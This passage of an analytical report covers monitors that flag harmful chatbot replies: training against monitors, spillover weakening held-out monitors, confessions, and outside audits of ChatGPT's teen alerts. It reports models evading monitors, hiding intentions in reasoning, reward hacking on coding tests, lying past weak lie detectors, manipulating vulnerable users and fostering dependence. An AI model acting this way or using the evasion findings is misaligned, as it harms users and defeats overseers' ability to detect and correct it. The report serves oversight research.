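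OpenAI later built a system to check past training runs and found that some of its own graders, the language models that score replies during training, had been able to read the reasoning too. This affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage, because the graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and scores on a test of how well a monitor could read the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that test, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

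OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft before publication. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the company and said its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The reviewer put the chance that the training had taught the models not to mention dangerous goals in their reasoning at perhaps 3%.

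The evidence could not rule this out, because a rare effect can go unnoticed in a very large training run. Suppose a grader lowered the score in one of every 1,000 affected episodes. If 1.5% of episodes were affected, that would be 15 in a million, far too few to change the average score noticeably. But if the run involved ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer suggests is possible, those episodes would contain about 150 million tokens. The experiments OpenAI cited as reassurance tested other changes in the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and their results might not apply to a habit of mentioning bad intentions.

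The same kind of mistake could expose a held-out monitor. A grader might reuse the monitor's instructions, or a shared data store might attach its flags to conversations later used for training. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the sample would almost certainly include one. The chance falls to 78% if 1.5% were exposed, and to 1% if 0.01% were. For rare leaks, developers can automate a check that changes only the material that is supposed to be hidden and tests whether the reward changes.

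A monitor's verdicts can also affect a new model indirectly. Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by an older one, so if the older model learned to avoid the monitor's flags, the new one may learn to avoid them too. The monitor might then not be fully held out, even if developers never used its verdicts to train the new model.

### How training against one monitor can weaken another

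Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training may not be enough if developers train against a similar monitor. In what researchers call feedback spillover, training against one measure changes what a measure kept out of training can detect.

In July 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety research group, tested this with Qwen3-8B on a coding task where the model could earn the reward by passing one visible test without solving the problem. The researchers subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the reward and tracked several other monitors that had no influence on training. They used a weaker and a stronger language model as monitors, each in one version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. They also used two probes that read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so a probe could get worse only if the text changed.

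Training against the weaker language-model monitor seemed to weaken the probes, and training against a probe seemed to weaken all the language-model monitors, though the latter result had wide margins of error. When the researchers trained against the stronger language-model monitor, it mostly remained effective, and most of the other monitors improved. Several monitors also got slightly worse in control runs with no monitor in the reward, so ordinary training can degrade a monitor without spillover from training against another.

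In one run, the researchers trained against the weaker language-model monitor. The held-out stronger monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. It still scored the cheating as suspicious, but it also gave honest code higher suspicion scores than before. If its scores followed bell curves, it would have caught 92% of the cheating before training and 14% afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

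Moving the threshold may recover some of the lost performance. When the held-out monitors got worse, it was more often because they gave cheating lower scores than because they could no longer distinguish it from honest work. Suppose harmful replies score 7 on average and harmless ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 5.3 gives a 1% false-positive rate and catches 95% of harmful replies. After training, the averages fall to 4.5 and 1. The old threshold now catches only about 20% of harmful replies, although the gap between the averages (d′) has shrunk only from 4 to 3.5 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold to about 3.3 restores the 1% false-positive rate and catches 88%.

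*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a similar problem in monitors that developers had trained against directly. By step 720, all of these monitors failed to flag a set of known cheating responses at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model rarely cheated. The researchers suggest recalibrating or updating the monitors during training, but they had not tested this.

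The Aether results come from a few dozen runs of one small model on one coding task, with no conversations, so they can't show whether training against a flattery monitor would weaken a monitor for emotional dependence. They are mainly useful for showing that a developer has to measure spillover rather than assume it is absent.

Wong and colleagues found stronger spillover on their own coding task. They trained against one language model monitor, whose accuracy fell by 43%. Three monitors built on other developers' models had no influence on training, but their accuracy still fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These figures come from three runs and have wide margins of error. Still, using another developer's model as the held-out monitor did not prevent a loss of accuracy.

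The researchers also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made errors at random. These monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

### The case for and against training on verdicts

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest view in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method they use to find out how the model produced it. If they do, the model learns to defeat the method, and they lose it when they most need it. Training on the verdicts of a monitor that reads only conversations doesn't literally break this rule, but the same argument applies whenever that monitor is the only way to find a harm.

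Others reply that all training of this kind relies on imperfect measures. The researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internal activations, and thinks experiments should decide. Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, answers that the real issue is whether there is still a reliable detector that has been kept out of training. He worries that developers will adopt any useful technique until someone else proves that it hides bad behaviour.

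The monitor's accuracy seems to matter a great deal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR used a lie detector in training. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, the model lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. SHIELD, the monitor for companion chatbots, caught 59% of inappropriate replies. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a monitor with that detection rate looks like a poor training signal.

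The most favourable evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trained models to lower their scores on probes for harmful or dishonest content. When the probes stayed fixed, the model soon achieved low scores while still behaving harmfully. When the probes were continually updated on the changing model, its behaviour improved. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

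One of their examples closely resembles sycophancy. A user who believed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed asked for a persuasive article with real evidence. The original model wrote the article, while the trained one told the user that the dinosaur was real.

New probes built after this training distinguished honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. This is evidence against Nanda's worry that repeatedly updating a probe would teach a model to stop representing honesty in a way probes can read. But the new probes were built and tested with text from the same collection used to build the probes for this training. After the training against harmful content, the models often produced empty or garbled answers instead of clear refusals.

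Developers can also respond to a flag without training on it directly. If a monitor flags many conversations like the electrician's, developers can look for the fault in the reward that caused them, such as too much weight on thumbs ratings, and correct it. The monitor's verdicts still influence training this way, but correcting the reward may also reduce flattery that the monitor doesn't detect.

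*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should use some measures in training and keep others in reserve. This seems the most sensible approach for chat models, because a developer that never trains on evidence of sycophancy leaves users with a harm it knows about, while one that trains on all its evidence can't tell how much harm remains.

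### Confessions

Another approach is to train the chat model to report its own faults, with a reward that doesn't affect the reward for its answer. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI call these reports confessions. The model first answers the user, then writes a separate report on whether it behaved as it should have. A judge scores that report only for honesty.

Suppose a flattering answer gets a reward of 0.8 (the figures here are invented). The judge adds 1 point for an honest confession, or 1 point for a denial if it accepts the denial, which happens with probability q. The total reward is 1.8 for confessing and averages 0.8 + q for denying, so confessing has the higher reward unless the judge always accepts the denial. If the developer also subtracts 0.5 from the answer's reward whenever the model confesses, the total for confessing falls to 1.3, and denying has the higher average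 reward when q is above 0.5. The method therefore depends on developers never using a confession to lower the answer's reward.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way rarely failed to report misbehaviour. For sycophancy, the result depends on whether the judge can recognise it. A judge that doesn't recognise praise for the electrician's theory as sycophantic will accept a denial and may mark an honest confession as false.

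Confessions also come from the same parameters as the answers, so training one can affect the other. *Split Personality Training* instead trains honest reporting into a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model writes its normal answers, so this training can't change those answers.

How often a model admits failure can change unpredictably when training doesn't reward admitting it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The runs ended with similar success rates, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the models admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers restarted training from one saved midpoint and changed only the random sampling, the final share still ranged from 11% to 88%. A developer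 that relies on these admissions therefore needs to test them again after every training run, even if the model's other abilities haven't changed.

### A working procedure

A developer can use two monitors, a working monitor whose verdicts may influence training and a reserve monitor whose verdicts may not. Only the working monitor should act in the live service. If a monitor steers or replaces replies and the developer later trains on those conversations, its verdicts have already shaped the training data. Removing those conversations doesn't solve the problem, because that filters the data by verdict. The reserve monitor should therefore only read stored transcripts.

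A separate team should hold the reserve monitor's labels, instructions and verdicts in storage that neither the training staff nor the training code can access. The reserve monitor and the working monitor should learn from different labels and, where possible, use different models. The team should record the reserve monitor's d′ for each type of harm before training starts and measure it again afterwards to check for spillover from the working monitor.

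Someone outside the training team should keep a log of every use of a verdict from either monitor. Each entry should record who saw the verdict, how much detail they saw and what they changed as a result. An informal remark that the new model "looks bad on dependence" belongs in the log if it leads someone to adjust the data. The automated leak check can test whether the log is complete. If changing a reserve verdict changes any reward, someone has missed a connection between the verdicts and the reward.

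The developer should decide in advance how often to consult the reserve monitor, perhaps once halfway through training and once before release. In the Aether runs, monitors tended to weaken gradually, so a check during training could catch the problem early. But each check also gives staff something to optimise for. The team can limit this by reporting only a pass or a fail for each type of harm. Five such results can distinguish between at most 32 versions, whereas staff could learn much more about what the monitor detects from a list of flagged conversations.

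After each training run, people should label new conversations with the new model, including some that neither monitor flagged, some where the user seemed content, and some with users who appear vulnerable. Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of simulated users were easy to exploit, the model learned to manipulate those users while treating the others well.

A developer with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) shows that developers can partly predict which ones an update will damage most, and so recheck those first.

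The developer should also state in advance how large a fall in d′ will trigger action. With n harmful and m harmless conversations, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√(1/n + 1/m + d′² / (2(n + m))).

With 200 harmful and 200 harmless conversations and a d′ of 2, the standard error of d′ is about 0.12, and the standard error of the difference between two such measurements is about 0.17. A fall of 0.5 would then be hard to explain by chance. It would also matter in practice, because at a false-positive rate of 1% the monitor would catch 20% of harmful conversations instead of 37%. With only 100 of each, the same fall would be about two standard errors, so the developer should label more conversations before drawing a conclusion.

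| Result on the new labels | Response |
|---|---|
| d′ steady, sensitivity lower at the old threshold | Reset the threshold using new harmless conversations |
| d′ down by 0.5 or more | Stop relying on the monitor's clean verdicts, check for leaks, and retrain or replace it |
| d′ steady, but people find more harm | Delay the release and look for the cause in the reward or the data |

If the reserve monitor detects a serious harm, the developer should use that evidence to fix the model, because protecting users matters more than keeping a monitor held out. The developer should then record in the log that the monitor is no longer in reserve, and build a new one with new labels before the next training run.

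## Having outsiders test the monitor

A developer controls what outsiders learn from its monitor, even if the monitor is another company's model, is trained on clinicians' labels and has its verdicts kept out of the chat model's training. The developer sets the threshold, decides which harms to count and picks the figures to publish. It also earns more when people use the service more, so it has a reason to prefer a monitor that finds little. A developer can also leave a good monitor unused, as Adler says OpenAI did with its classifiers in Allan Brooks's case.

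Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2, and the developer publishes how many flagged conversations its reviewers confirm as harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor catches 37% of harmful conversations. If the developer raises the threshold to cut that rate to 0.1%, the monitor catches 14%. The published count falls by 63%, even though users are having the same conversations. The developer may have had a good reason to raise the threshold, such as an overloaded review team, but outsiders who see only the count can't tell whether the threshold rose or the model became safer.

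### Figures that nobody else can check

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, self-harm and similar problems, and how often ChatGPT's replies met its standards. Three former US consumer-protection officials objected in a brief for Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified the conversations and had not committed to regular updates. OpenAI had also warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It was also unclear how independent its clinicians were and whether their evaluations would become public.

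A developer shouldn't have to keep a poor detector just to make its figures comparable over time. Suppose harmful conversations fall from 1,000 to 500 a day while a better detector raises sensitivity from 40% to 80%. The developer would report 400 cases a day both times, hiding the improvement. It could avoid this by running both detectors on the same conversations for a month and publishing both results. Outsiders would then know how much of any change in reported cases came from the new detector, though they would still have to trust the developer's counts.

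### What an outside tester needs

| Requirement | What it makes possible | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The live product, on ordinary accounts | Testing the chat model, the monitor and the response together | The tester may examine a model without the memory, routing or alerts that users get |
| Test cases with known answers | Counting the harm that the monitor misses | Nobody can say whether the monitor was right to stay silent |
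| Flag logs | Counting false alarms, and finding flags that led to no action | The tester sees only the final response |
| Freedom to publish | Reporting bad results | The developer can suppress them |

An alert can be missing for several reasons. The monitor may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have dismissed the flag, or the message to the parent may have failed. Outside testers need the logs to tell which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

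The test cases should include long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which examined how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, found that models often replied appropriately in brief exchanges but did much worse in longer ones. The cases should also include harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. The testers should write down the correct verdict for each case before running it.

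### The ChatGPT for Teens assessment

Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for sensible use of digital media, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) assesses a mode that OpenAI announced on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17. The mode adds classifiers, instructions and settings to the ordinary ChatGPT. If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI can alert the parent to signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since September, an eating disorder.

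The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts between 13 July and 28 September, about half of them before the launch. Its main set contained 390 mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. They played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none led to an alert. Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the institute used for its larger sets of prompts.

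| | Account used before launch | Account used after launch | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 990 prompts | 450 prompts | One conversation each |
| Called for a crisis resource | 541 prompts | 251 prompts | All conversations |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Under an hour | No alert |

OpenAI rejected the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said that linking an adult's account to a teenager's can take several hours because OpenAI checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting the teenager to the wrong person. Once the accounts are linked, the company aims to send alerts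 within an hour.

The institute checked its accounts and found that some links were less than three hours old during the tests and others were older. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts fell into each group.

That number determines how much the test shows. If n accounts had working alerts and none produced one, the highest sensitivity that is still reasonably consistent with the result is

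s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

the value at which n misses in a row would happen 5% of the time. With 13 accounts, s is 21%. With six it is 39%, and with three it is 63%. These limits assume independent tests, and the testers reused four characters, so the true limits are probably higher. The result is still bad for a monitor that parents may rely on, because the disclosures were explicit and at least some of the links were old enough to work.

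The monitor's sensitivity should be measured by topic rather than by prompt, because all 450 prompts went to one account and OpenAI may have designed the monitor not to repeat an alert on the same subject. That account produced one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic. The monitor therefore caught both topics, though two alerts in 450 prompts might suggest a sensitivity below 1%. The alerts did not give the time of the conversation, which would make it harder for a parent to respond.

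The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on the severity of a message, but its data allow other explanations. The new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were paid and their links had probably been working for longer. The first alert after the launch came on 28 August, only three days into that round of testing, so it can't have required weeks of history unless the testers had used the account earlier. In a follow-up, testers could open free and paid accounts, link them all a week in advance, fill half with homework questions and then run the same crisis conversation on each.

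Testers spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen mode, even when they said they were 13. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too early.

The share of crisis prompts that received any resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, and the share that received a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. With 201 prompts, the three-point fall could easily be chance, but the ten-point fall is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18. Both findings can be true, because the institute used the same prompts in both rounds, whereas OpenAI's total would rise if more teenagers mentioned a crisis. The underlying model may also have changed between the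 two rounds, and the institute did not measure how well its raters agreed.

The assessment also found a harm that the alerts don't cover. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself. It replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," when told that the user's friends thought the user talked to it too much.

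In another conversation, a tester played a teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. If OpenAI trained a preference model on the answer, the reward would partly reflect the preferences of someone who appeared to be psychotic.

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. OpenAI also saw a draft and proposed factual corrections, but had no say in the findings. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", so the funding doesn't seem to have softened this verdict. Funding could still influence which products and questions a tester chooses.

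### Why the test says little about false alarms

Testers who invent crises can find missed alerts, because they know that an alert should arrive, but they learn almost nothing about how often the monitor alerts parents for no reason. The institute did find that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), although the psychiatrists had judged that none needed one. But these false alarms were in the chat model's own replies, not in alerts to parents.

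To measure false alerts, testers would need accounts on which teenagers who are not at risk discuss sad novels, training diets or a friend's family troubles. By the formula above, even 1,000 such accounts with no alerts would show only that the false-positive rate was probably below 0.3%. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a teenager in crisis and the monitor caught 60% of those accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would still mean that five in six alerts were false.

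Flag logs would make it much easier to measure how often alerts are correct. Clinicians could label a random sample of 400 alerts sent to real parents and estimate the share that were correct to within about five percentage points. Missed crises would still be hard to find in real traffic because they would be rare among the unflagged conversations, so outside testers need invented cases as well as logs.

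### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outsiders without private logs can try to predict from public conversations how often a deployed model misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5 graders labelled the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in live traffic.

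They then repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to the release of their transcripts. For each of three GPT-5 models, the researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If the prediction were 10 cases per 10,000 replies, a typical error would put the real rate at about 4 or 24. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

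*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the WildChat test to five models, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for replies in which the model concealed its uncertainty.

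An outsider could use these predictions about the chat model to check a monitor's published results. Suppose the prediction from WildChat is that 0.1% of replies foster emotional reliance, and the developer reports confirmed flags on 0.01%. With the average error, the real rate would be between 0.04% and 0.24%, so the monitor would be catching between 4% and 24% of these replies. With an error of a factor of 11, the real rate could be as low as 0.009%, and the monitor might be catching nearly all of them. A gap like this justifies asking the developer for an explanation, but doesn't prove that the monitor is failing.

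WildChat is least useful for testing the cases where this kind of monitoring is most needed. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so there was little time for dependence or a delusion to build up. The graders also judged only the final reply. The categories included emotional reliance and mental health, but sycophancy was not a separate category. Errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour that mainly involves using tools or completing longer tasks as for the rest.

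The same graders labelled the predicted replies and the live ones, so the accuracy figures can't reveal a harm that the graders overlook. OpenAI also ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems as its live service, which an outsider using the developer interface may not be able to do. Only OpenAI could compare the predictions with live traffic. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that other developers make the same comparison for their own models and that someone build newer public collections with longer conversations.

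### What the attorneys general asked for

Attorneys General (2025) from 42 US states and other jurisdictions asked 13 companies for much of this access in a letter dated 9 December 2025. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of Replika and Character.AI. The letter links sycophancy to reward training and gives thumbs ratings as an example.

The attorneys general asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", wording that had appeared in Georgetown Law's brief five weeks earlier. The attorneys general did not define this separation. For a monitor, it would have to mean at least that the person who sets the threshold does not report to the person responsible for growth.

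They also asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and for child-safety assessments shared with auditors and regulators. They wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also requested public incident logs, statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and notices to users exposed to harmful replies. If companies met all these requests, outsiders could check a monitor's published results against complaints, incidents and their own tests.

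Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains that joint letters like this one have no legal force, but they put companies on notice and can strengthen a later lawsuit. The legal duties come from the laws the letter cites, which cover defective products, warnings about risks, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

Two of those laws deal specifically with children online. According to the letter, Maryland requires companies to assess the impact of their online products, and Vermont imposes a duty of care. A company that assesses its own product chooses the method, so such an assessment is not an outside audit.

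The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* gives 16 January 2026 as the deadline for companies to commit to changes. Microsoft and Google declined to comment when the letter became public, according to Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025). There seems to be no public record of how any company answered the individual requests, but the attorneys general asked for replies by email, so some companies may have answered privately.

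States have since turned to subpoenas and lawsuits, which can compel an answer. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on subjects including user engagement, retention and sycophancy. By 18 October eight states had sued the company under consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). A subpoena might reveal how OpenAI set a threshold and who objected. But investigations examine what a company has already done, often years later, and can't replace a test repeated after every major update.

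### Privacy, security and cost

Sheahan and Carroll say that developers usually can't share real conversations because of privacy. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't apply to test accounts. The teenagers in the institute's conversations were invented, so OpenAI could release the complete flag logs for those accounts without exposing a real user.

To grade real alerts, the tester could write instructions for the developer to run on its own servers, returning only totals. Clinicians would still need to check the grading by reading some conversations, which they could do on the developer's premises, using conversations from people who had agreed to it. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer should also report how often the monitor flags each group.

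The security argument for hiding a monitor's details applies mainly to misuse monitors. With sycophancy, the larger risk is that the developer learns the test cases and trains on them. Testers should keep some cases secret and replace any they publish. The institute's assessment quotes many of its prompts, so good replies to those prompts next year would prove little.

Testers also have reason to keep their accounts secret from the developer, which could treat those accounts differently. But secrecy makes mistakes like the one OpenAI alleged more likely, because the developer can't confirm that an account is ready. A notice telling every parent whether alerts are active would solve this problem without identifying the testers, and would also help real families.

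Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. If two clinicians each spent 20 minutes on each of 400 alerts, labelling would take about 270 hours. The maker of a small companion app might struggle to pay for that. Paying testers directly would also make them depend on the company they were judging. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund according to their number of users, and an outside body could choose the testers.
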